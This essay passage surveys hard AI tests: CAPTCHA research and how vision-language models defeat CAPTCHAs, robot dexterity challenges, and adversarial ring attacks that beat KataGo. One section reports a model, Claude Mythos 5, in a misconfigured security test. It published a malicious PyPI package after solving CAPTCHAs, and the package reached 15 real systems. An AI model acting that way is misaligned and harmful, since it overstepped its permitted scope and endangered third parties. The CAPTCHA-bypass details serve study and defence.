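The November scores show that selecting questions this way did not produce a test that was hard for the next generation of models. On single attempts, the exam was nearly saturated the day it came out. The stricter measure leaves more room to tell the best models apart, since Astra's 2.2% error rate becomes a 7.6% shortfall on families. That should keep the exam useful for longer, though correcting Astra's errors on its ten or so weak families would be enough to saturate this measure too.

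Google is already looking for replacement questions. It is running a public contest until December 15 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Winners share $50,000 worth of merchandise from Kaggle, the Google-owned site that hosts the exam, and Rojas reports that their questions should help shape future versions. Google has also kept 432 of the exam's current questions private so that developers can't train on them.

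## CAPTCHAs from distorted text to interactive puzzles

A CAPTCHA protects a website only while people pass it and programs fail, whereas Humanity's First Exam can still rank models after they have all become good at it.

In November 1999 the news site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote one for theirs. MIT beat Carnegie Mellon by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

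*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) used this poll to show why websites need to tell people from automated programs, or bots. Bots were also signing up for thousands of free email accounts a minute. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

### The argument that either outcome is useful

Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people can pass and current computer programs can't. They accept that nobody can prove a program will never pass such a test, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is a program that passes it. So they borrow an approach from cryptography. Some encryption is secure only if nobody can quickly factor very large numbers, which cryptographers assume but have not proved. Similarly, a CAPTCHA is secure only if nobody can solve a particular AI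 problem much better than the best known methods do.

The formal definition of a CAPTCHA requires that at least a fraction α of people pass with a probability above β. It also requires that any program that passes with a probability above η can be used to solve a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. For distorted text, the problem is to identify the word in a randomly altered picture of it.

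A CAPTCHA lets websites tell people from machines unless somebody breaks it, in which case AI researchers gain a solution to a problem they had considered hard. Von Ahn and colleagues hoped that CAPTCHAs would therefore lead security researchers, and even malicious programmers, to advance AI. They also noted that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. Breaking a CAPTCHA would matter less than breaking encryption, because a website could switch to a new problem and nothing from the past would be exposed.

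The argument works only if the test doesn't depend on secrets. Von Ahn and colleagues imagine a test that shows a paragraph, either taken from a secret book or written by a text-generating program, and asks whether it makes sense. Anyone with the book could pass without advancing AI, so they don't count this as a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA's code has to be public, and only the random choices behind each puzzle stay hidden.

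Von Ahn and colleagues also showed that a small gap between people and machines is enough, because a website can set several puzzles in a row. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and programs solve it 50% of the time. If the website sets ten puzzles and requires eight right answers, people get in 93% of the time and programs 5.5% of the time. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. People won't keep solving puzzles for long, and von Ahn and colleagues thought that slow CAPTCHAs were probably useless. If programs are better than people at the puzzle, more puzzles only make things worse for people.

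The claim that breaking a CAPTCHA advances AI has not held up so well. An attacker can simply pay people to solve the puzzles. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, describe commercial services, known as CAPTCHA farms, that combine hired people with AI models. It is also now mostly general progress in AI that leads to broken CAPTCHAs, rather than the reverse. Wang and colleagues note that earlier attackers had to train a program for each kind of puzzle, while today's vision-language models can handle many kinds without special training. Companies developed those models for purposes other than solving CAPTCHAs.

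### Distorted text

The search engine AltaVista was the first to use a test of this kind in practice. It asked people to read slightly distorted characters before registering a web page. The text-recognition software sold at the time could not read them.

In 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed Gimpy, a distorted-text test that Yahoo used to keep bots out of its chat rooms. Two years later, software from a team at the University of California, Berkeley solved about 30% of Gimpy's puzzles, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's article *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). *Video CAPTCHAs* mentions reported success rates of up to 60% against the distorted text on Microsoft's Hotmail.

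A bot that solves 30% of CAPTCHAs can open about 300 accounts in 1,000 attempts, even though 30% would be a poor score on most benchmarks. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) call even a 50% pass rate a critical failure and think the machine success rate has to be close to zero.

Convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognize patterns in images, made distorted text an unreliable barrier to bots. According to Liu and colleagues, these networks became more accurate than people at reading the text. Designers could add more distortion, but that also made the text harder for people to read.

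Some text CAPTCHAs stayed hard for some models. In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model on 20 kinds of CAPTCHA. It read distorted words correctly 98.5% of the time, compared with 84% for people. On the benchmark's classic character CAPTCHAs, the model scored only 32%, compared with 92% for people. The model may have done better on words partly because the other letters in a word help to identify an unclear one. Wikipedia kept using a character-based CAPTCHA until 2026.

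### Image grids

In 2014 Google introduced a checkbox labeled "I'm not a robot". If its software still flagged a visitor as a possible bot, the visitor had to pass an image test, such as clicking on every picture that contained a traffic light. Designers had assumed that machines couldn't reliably identify objects in varied scenes.

By 2016, researchers at Columbia University could pass the image test about 70% of the time, 爱范儿 reports. In 2024, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich built a custom model to test Google's system and found the system easy to break.

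Liu and colleagues credit vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network from the early 2020s, with closing the gap between people and machines on this kind of test. That seems too late, given the result from 2016. Roundtable Research's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* says this kind of image classification was solved in the early 2010s, when deep learning greatly improved object recognition. If that is right, image recognition was already good enough when Google introduced its checkbox, and attackers only had to apply it.

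The best-known comparison of people and bots from this period is a 2023 study by Searles and colleagues, *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. On the types of CAPTCHA they could compare, people were right 50% to 85% of the time and bots 85% to 100%. The researchers measured the human figures themselves but took the bot figures from earlier studies of attacks. The bot figures are probably too high, because researchers tend to publish attacks that work, and the websites may have changed their puzzles since. But however well bots do, a test that people fail 15% to 50% of the time is a problem because it turns away a lot of customers.

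### Scoring visitors in the background

Many websites have responded by giving visitors fewer tests. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 tracks how a visitor behaves and scores each visit from 0 to 1 for how likely the visitor is to be human. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has a similar system called Turnstile. In 2026, Wikipedia replaced its character test with hCaptcha, a service that relies mainly on analyzing behavior. Only about one user in a thousand now gets a visual puzzle.

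These systems are not CAPTCHAs in the 2003 sense, because an attacker doesn't have to solve a recognized AI problem to get a good score, and because the systems presumably work better if attackers don't know exactly how the score is determined.

They also need a lot of information about people. According to the United Nations University, Google's reCAPTCHA collects browsing history, mouse movements, the user's internet address and details of the computer, including its installed fonts. The French data protection authority objected that Google was using excessive personal data for purposes other than security. A person who fails also has no puzzle to retry. Cloudflare acknowledges on its support pages that real people can get stuck in repeated checks, for example because of a browser extension or their network.

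No single advance in AI has ended this generation of tests. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which programs learned to imitate human patterns of interaction well enough to pass behavior-based CAPTCHAs. Roundtable Research found that AI agents still complete CAPTCHAs in measurably different ways from people, even when they recognize every image. Both findings can be right, because those programs were trained to imitate human movement and ordinary agents are not. Background scores may therefore catch many undisguised agents but be much less effective against a determined attacker.

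### Interactive puzzles

When a background score is inconclusive, a website may still ask the visitor to solve a puzzle. Companies such as Arkose Labs developed puzzles that require some reasoning as well as recognition, such as rotating an object to match another or finding the right icon. Earlier vision software could name the objects in such a puzzle but couldn't follow its instructions, while language models that accept images can do both.

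MCA-Bench gives an early picture of which puzzles still worked. Its makers took a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it separately for each of the 20 types. These are nine of the results:

| Puzzle | Trained model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic question in text | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Distorted word | 98.5% | 84.0% |
| Common-sense question in text | 97.0% | 86.0% |
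| Picking squares in a 3×3 grid | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Lining up layers with sliders | 55.0% | 72.0% |
| Sliding a block into place | 36.0% | 74.0% |
| Rotating an image | 28.0% | 76.0% |
| Arithmetic answered by clicking | 2.5% | 78.0% |
| Swapping pieces of a 3×3 jigsaw | 1.5% | 80.5% |

The model beat people on seven of the 20 types, but its average score over all 20 was 64%, compared with 86% for people. It had no trouble with arithmetic in a text question but almost always failed when it had to answer by clicking on the image, so the calculation probably didn't cause the failures.

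Some of the low scores may reflect the set-up more than the difficulty of the puzzles. The model received images only 224 pixels on a side, which makes exact positions hard to judge. For puzzles with sliders, the benchmark also scores whether the movement has a plausible path, speed and duration, and people failed those puzzles about a quarter of the time.

### Which puzzles stayed hard in 2025

Wang and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 378 puzzles of 18 types. None of the models had special training for the task. They reliably solved puzzles that require recognition but little interaction, such as choosing a picture of a particular animal, at about the same speed and cost as a person.

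Five types stayed hard. They require clicking on things in a given order, placing a dot at an exact spot, selecting an area, adding up the numbers on several dice, or picking the right patches of an image. The models' written reasoning was often correct, but a model could explain which object to click and then give coordinates that missed it, or describe how to add up the dice and then miscount the dots. Better instructions, worked examples and repeated attempts did not fix this.

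Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a CAPTCHA now depends less on what the picture shows than on how precisely the solver has to locate and count things. To test this, they redesigned the animal puzzle to require precise location and some counting, and the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%. Models also had trouble with exact positions in BlindTest and ActiveVision.

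A redesigned CAPTCHA is worth using only if people can still pass it easily, and a puzzle built around the known weaknesses of particular models may not stop later ones.

Wang and colleagues also assume that tools would make little difference, reasoning that better mouse control won't help a model that can't find the right spot. They treat their results as an upper limit on what agents could do. The later ActiveVision results count against this view, because models scored much higher when they could write their own image-processing code.

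A puzzle type that looks fairly safe on single attempts can be a weak defense on a site that allows retries, even if a model's accuracy doesn't improve from one attempt to the next. If a model solves such a puzzle 30% of the time and the site allows three attempts, each with a fresh puzzle, the model gets in about 66% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate success under limited retries this way.

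### Next-Gen CAPTCHAs

By early 2026 the leading models had mastered some of the older puzzles. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved an animal-selection puzzle every time. On Bingo, where the solver swaps two pictures to complete a line, models scored 80% to 90%. Liu and colleagues think models do well on these puzzles because they break down into a few short steps that an agent can check as it goes.

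They then designed 27 new types of CAPTCHA that target five suspected weaknesses. Some require the solver to interpret shadows, reflections or layers, and others to count holes. Others show information only over time, such as a shape that is visible only while it moves. The rest require the solver to keep track of something no longer on the screen, or to act precisely, such as by dragging a jigsaw piece. For 25 of the types, a program can generate any number of puzzles along with their answers.

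People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The models operated a real web browser and had one attempt at each puzzle:

| Model | Average score | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9% | $3,122 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.2% | $6.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0% | $224 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% | $50 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 1.3% | $27 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (Alibaba) | 0.9% | $28 |

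More reasoning helped only a little. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest. The models often focused on the right part of the page but took the wrong action. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent clicked the submit button without dragging any pieces.

The gap of about 93 points is partly due to how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90% of a sample from it. But the puzzles really were hard for the models of the time. A model could have scored well above 6% and still met the 30% limit, and five other models did about as badly as Gemini 3 Flash.

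The harness also contributed to the failures. At each step, it gave the model a still screenshot and a list of the page's interactive elements. A shape that appears only through motion can't be seen in one screenshot, so even a model with perfect vision might fail those puzzle types. This can't be the whole explanation, because every model also scored zero on types that don't require motion, such as counting holes.

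Liu and colleagues argue that the cost would deter attackers. For example, GPT-5.2's scores by puzzle type imply that it solved 8 of 135 puzzles, at about $390 per success. But Gemini 3 Flash's scores imply that it solved 14 of 519, at about 46 cents per success. Forty-six cents is a lot to pay for one spam account but very little for a scarce concert ticket. The cost would therefore protect only some websites, unless the others also limited the number of attempts.

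All the models in the table date from late 2025 or early 2026. Newer models may do much better on these puzzles, as they have on ARC-AGI-3, another interactive test.

Companies that sell CAPTCHAs can keep changing them. hCaptcha says its puzzles are designed to adapt as frontier models improve. In June 2026, Google introduced a different kind of check, in which people make hand gestures in front of a webcam while software tracks their knuckles. It has also tested one in which people scan a code with their phone. Anyone with a phone can do this easily, so the check tests whether visitors have a phone rather than their ability to solve a puzzle.

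### Two reports from September 2026

Evidence about newer models is mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) described four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public index of Python software. It needed an account to do that, and signing up required passing a CAPTCHA.

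Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, notes that the transcript of the model's reasoning runs to 1,022 pages, hundreds of them about CAPTCHAs. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, remarks that the model wrote the malicious code easily but struggled to get past the picture puzzle. Moravec drew much the same contrast in 1988.

According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), Mythos 5 had no difficulty with distorted text and correctly read "VyQbT" from an image. It had much more trouble with puzzles that asked which animal was the odd one out, and spent a long time comparing nearly identical pictures of crocodiles and frogs. Even after it learned to find the right answers, it kept failing because it reasoned for more than two minutes and exceeded the website's time limit.

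At about the same time, 爱范儿 reported that GPT-6 had completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels include finding Waldo in a crowded picture, drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) presented the two stories together. He pointed out that none of the reports about GPT-6 Astra was official and wrote that it was hard to know what to believe.

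The two reports are compatible, because one describes how long a model took and the other whether a model finished. Mythos 5 also finished. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch article, reports that the model passed the first CAPTCHA and eventually the later ones too. If GPT-6 Astra needed hours and many failed attempts to complete the game, its performance may have differed less from Mythos 5's than the headlines suggest.

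The tests also differed. The CAPTCHA on PyPI guards a real website and has a time limit, and its supplier has a commercial reason to replace puzzles that bots can solve. The game is entertainment, and players can work out some of its rules by trial and error. One commenter on Schneier's article had to do this to learn which pictures the game counted as vegetables, and another looked up help for a tic-tac-toe level. Because the levels are fixed, a model could also have had written help from its training data or a web search. Still, several commenters got stuck, so completing all 48 levels would be impressive even with some help.

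Differences between the models and their harnesses probably mattered too. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was much more accurate at finding things on a screen, which helps with clicking, dragging and parking cars in the puzzles. Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test and had to work out how to view the puzzle and click on the pictures. A harness made for using websites would have spared it some of that work, but it would still have had to compare the crocodiles.

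Neither report gives a pass rate, so they can't show how well current models do on CAPTCHAs in general. But they show that a CAPTCHA can delay a capable agent for a long time without stopping it. Mythos 5 eventually answered the CAPTCHA quickly enough, registered with a temporary email address and published three versions of its package. According to InternetUA, these were later downloaded to 15 real systems.

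## Household and factory work by robots

Handling real objects, which can slip, bend or break, is the oldest example of something that people find easy and machines find hard, and a large part of what Moravec had in mind. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba and several factory robots, traces the work back to Heinrich Ernst in his essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025). By 1961, Ernst had a computer-controlled arm at MIT that could pick up and stack blocks. The most common robot hand today is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s.

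### Why doors and laundry are hard

To open a door, a robot has to grip the knob and twist it quite hard, then pull along the door's arc. If it pulls hard in any other direction, its hand tends to slip off. A person feels the slip starting and corrects it, but most robots have little or no sense of touch.

Clothes are hard for robots to handle because they change shape, and nobody can write a rule for every shape they might take. The roboticist Benjie Holson points out in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) that a wooden block lies on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways.

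Robots could learn from examples instead, but examples are scarce. The web has very little text on how to move your arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and hardly anyone could put it into words. So developers usually have a person steer the robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times, and train a neural network to imitate the recordings. In 2025 Holson thought this method could produce only fairly crude skills, accurate to 1 to 3 centimeters, because the person steering couldn't feel what the robot was touching or control its fingers well. That is accurate enough to fold towels, so Holson didn't take the popular laundry videos as a sign that robots could soon do everything else.

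Robots also use up time and materials when they fail during training, whereas a language model can get a million puzzles wrong using only computation. If a robot drops an egg, the egg is wasted and somebody has to clean up before the robot can try again.

### How current models control a robot

Most of the recent progress comes from *vision-language-action models*. These models take in pictures from the robot's cameras and an instruction in ordinary language, then predict how the robot's arms and hands should move next. Their basic design is the same as a language model's, but they predict movements instead of words. After each short movement, the model uses new pictures from the cameras to predict the next one.

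Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images. Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that such a model already understands what a teapot is and that someone might want to fill it. Developers then train the model on recordings from robots, and finally on demonstrations of the particular task.

Longer jobs also need a plan. Google DeepMind divides the work between two models, as Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. One plans the steps, tracks progress and detects when a step has failed. The other, a vision-language-action model, carries out each step.

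### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson published a list of 15 chores in September 2025 and offered medals to the first robots to do them. Brooks wrote that any eight-year-old could do all 15. An uncut video at normal speed had to show the robot working on its own, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The human baseline therefore comes from one person and measures only time.

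Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and the dress shirt to take 3 to 10 years. But in December 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* that it had done most of the tasks on the list. The table shows the status of each task when Holson posted a second list soon afterwards. Physical Intelligence did the tasks without a note.

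| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics, 18 seconds) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key (one-handed version unclaimed) |
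| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total seems to include peeling the orange, which the company itself doesn't count because the robot used a metal tool and tools were against the rules. The robot couldn't attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, a problem that more training wouldn't have fixed.

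A robot needs only one good video to win a medal, so a medal doesn't show how often it succeeds. On average, Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. Nobody measured people's success rate, but it is presumably close to 100%, which would put the robot more than 40 points behind.

The company collected under nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks, and about eight for the sock. It also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier robot training, but that model never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average. So knowledge from text and pictures was far from enough, and most of the robot's ability came from earlier practice at other physical tasks.

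Physical Intelligence's post gives no times, so the only indication of speed is Holson's limit of ten times as long as he took himself. A Chinese company later did the orange, key and sock tasks up to 35% faster than Physical Intelligence, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, but that could still be several times slower than a person. In his second list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, Holson dropped the rule against sped-up videos, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to follow it.

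Holson wrote that robots had done the first tasks about 15 months sooner than he expected. The new tasks include hammering in a nail, finding page 67 of a paperback and putting a cover on a duvet. Some are hard for people too. Holson can slide a fried egg onto a plate without breaking it only two times out of three, and the task of opening a granola bar was suggested to him by a preschool teacher, whose pupils need help with it.

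### Work at prepared sites

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence described two trials in working businesses. Robohorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot at a laundry ran without help 92% of the time, and that another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. If a person had to help the laundry robot for the other 8% of the time, that would be about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

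Google DeepMind's results from July 2026 were uneven, going by the figures in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. Both tasks require much the same twisting, so the robot probably had trouble lining up the thread. It closed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%.

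Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, with movements 20% to 30% faster. The increases in success rate look relative, so even the largest would double the rate, from 40% to 80% for a task like the ziplock bag.

The best-known result comes from two Mercedes-Benz production lines, one in Hungary and one in Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the cars on the line would need them. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

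This was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the line was running. Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, points out that human workers do this job with almost no errors. The robots' 96% success rate is only about four points lower, but that is a lot on a production line. If the rate applies to single brackets, a container holds ten brackets and errors are independent, about a third of containers would have a mistake (1 − 0.96^10 = 34%).

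### Simulations and unfamiliar homes

A production line is in some ways an easy place for a robot, because the parts and lighting hardly change. A simulation is even easier, because failures do no damage and objects behave only as the software specifies. But software rarely reproduces exactly how objects such as wet sponges and socks behave.

Researchers at Stanford have simulated 1,000 household activities, from turning on a radio to making a pizza. Stanford HAI's *behavior challenge charts the way forward for domestic robotics* describes a contest in which robots compete on 50 of them. A high score would be weak evidence of how well the same software would control a real robot in a real kitchen.

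Simulation may prove more useful for training than for testing. Abel reports that Google used another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate thousands of simulated trials and virtual copies of the workplaces because real recordings were scarce.

An unfamiliar home is the hardest of these settings. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Each step toward handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data, which turns days of recording into weeks or months.

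Robots have made some progress with new situations. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model it said had "open-world generalization", and showed it controlling a mobile robot as it cleaned up. A year later the company tested a newer model on tasks it hadn't been trained on. At first the model succeeded with an air fryer 5% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. Success rose to 95% after researchers spent about half an hour improving the instructions, but most households don't have a robotics researcher to do that. The model still couldn't make toast from a single command, though it could when someone talked it through the steps. None of these results measures how often a robot succeeds across many unfamiliar homes, which a buyer would most want to know.

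### The case that robots are just running late

Physical Intelligence argues that Moravec's paradox comes from a lack of data. Language models improved first because their training material was already on the web. On this view, robots will improve in the same way once they have enough recordings, and each new task will need fewer recordings.

The evidence for this is fairly good. An outsider wrote Holson's list, so the company couldn't pick tasks that suited its robot, and most of the list still fell in about three months. The comparison with the ordinary vision-language model shows that practice on some physical tasks carries over to others. Google DeepMind's smallest robot model can adapt to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Physical Intelligence has also studied how robot models become able to learn from videos of people as the models scale up. If that continues,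 data will be much less scarce, because people can film themselves doing chores far more cheaply than they can steer a robot through them.

Robots have progressed even further at running. Scientific American reports that a humanoid robot beat the human record for the half marathon in April 2026, and that others have since beaten Usain Bolt's sprint record. But running doesn't involve handling objects. Brooks told the magazine that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us into thinking" it has a person's general competence.

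### The case that touch is different

Brooks argues that when learning from data transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language, engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. For speech, they drew on decades of work on telephones, which had established which parts of a sound a listener needs. Cameras and writing served a similar purpose for images and language. Nobody has a comparable way to record, transmit and play back touch, so a robot company that collects only video is collecting the wrong data.

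People rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This takes her seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she drops and fumbles matches and takes four times as long.

Holson had largely agreed with Brooks, and expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robot had no force sensing, but it had cameras close to its fingers and could judge force from how things deform, such as how far a knife bends as it presses into the bread. This partly answers Brooks's point about signals, because it uses vision in place of touch, and the engineering for vision already exists. Visual data was enough for the robot to succeed about half the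 time at most of the tasks on Holson's list, though Brooks had written that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" for dexterity.

The match experiment also suggests that Holson's list may have been too lenient to show whether robots need a sense of touch. The woman with numb fingertips lit the match in about 28 seconds, and Holson's rules would have allowed her 70. A robot without touch can likewise win a medal by fumbling until it succeeds. A business would care about the extra time and failed attempts, which is probably where touch helps most. A robot also can't use cameras to find a key in a pocket.

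So the results are evidence that robots can do these chores without touch, but not that they can do so quickly and reliably. A robot that used only cameras and worked at close to human speed in homes it had never been in would be strong evidence against Brooks.

Forecasts differ widely. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the remaining gap a "few-years-away problem", as Scientific American reports. That September Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. A profitable version of the Mercedes-Benz trial within a few years would refute his forecast, but the trial itself doesn't, because a proof of concept needn't make money. Minas Liarokapis, who organized a humanoid robot event at Ancient Olympia, also expects dexterous work in homes to take more than ten years, according to Value the Markets' *Humanoid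 robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia*.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says they are at least six years away. He still expects a long wait between a good video of a robot and a product, because that is what happened with self-driving cars. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, and he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

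## Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

Robots are still worse than people at household chores, but computers long ago surpassed people at board games, which Moravec counted among the easier tasks for computers. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Go programs have become much stronger since then, yet researchers found that the best ones made a mistake most amateurs would avoid. Several attempts to fix it have failed.

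In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. It learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and KataGo then searches ahead by playing out the promising moves. *Visits* measure how much it searches before each move.

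### Training a program only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for KataGo's weaknesses automatically by training a second program, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary played fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

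When KataGo played without searching, the first adversary could win on a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring from outside, and captured it.

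This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move.

Although the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, it is otherwise a poor player. It ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it.

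Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually any opponent. Others have since used rings to beat several other top programs.

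### What the program misses about a ring

In this simplified position, B is KataGo, W is the attacker, and a dot is an empty point. The rest of the board is not shown.

```
W W W . W W W
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W . W B W
W B W W W B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

The ring of 16 black stones has one liberty left, the gap at the top. If White moves next, it captures the ring by filling the gap. If Black moves next, it can play in the center, capture the eight white stones there, and gain eight liberties.

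Real rings are larger, and the danger builds over many moves. An amateur can defend correctly almost every time by capturing the inner stones before the attacker closes in, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). KataGo plays elsewhere instead, and typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the ring.

Wu suggested a reason in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so information mostly moved across the board from each point to its neighbors. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. If the total coming from the east is three and the next stone has one liberty of its own, the network passes a total of four to the west.

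This works for a line of stones because the total stops at the end. In a ring, the total can go around again and include the same liberties two or three times. A ring with four liberties might then seem to have eight or twelve and appear safe.

The main evidence for this explanation is that the misjudgment usually disappears if someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the inner stones remain trapped. Wu also estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training did little to push KataGo toward a better method. He was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. But a different kind of network later turned out to have the same weakness, so the way information moves between neighbors can't be the whole explanation.

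### Three defenses

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started some of its practice games from positions that already contain rings (0.08% of games at first, later a few tenths of a percent). By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that version, it won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

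Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defenses. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. They trained new attackers against each defense. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker with that used to train the defended program.

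| Defense | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, with many stones one move from capture | 512 | 81% | 5% |
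| Nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The percentages in the last column include the computation used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from. Someone who already had that attacker would need much less. For the May 2024 version of KataGo, the extra training took about 293 days on one graphics processor, or 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The transformer's figure is as high as 467% because that program had little training. The new attack on it took about 409 processor-days on top of the old one, compared with 563 for the program itself.

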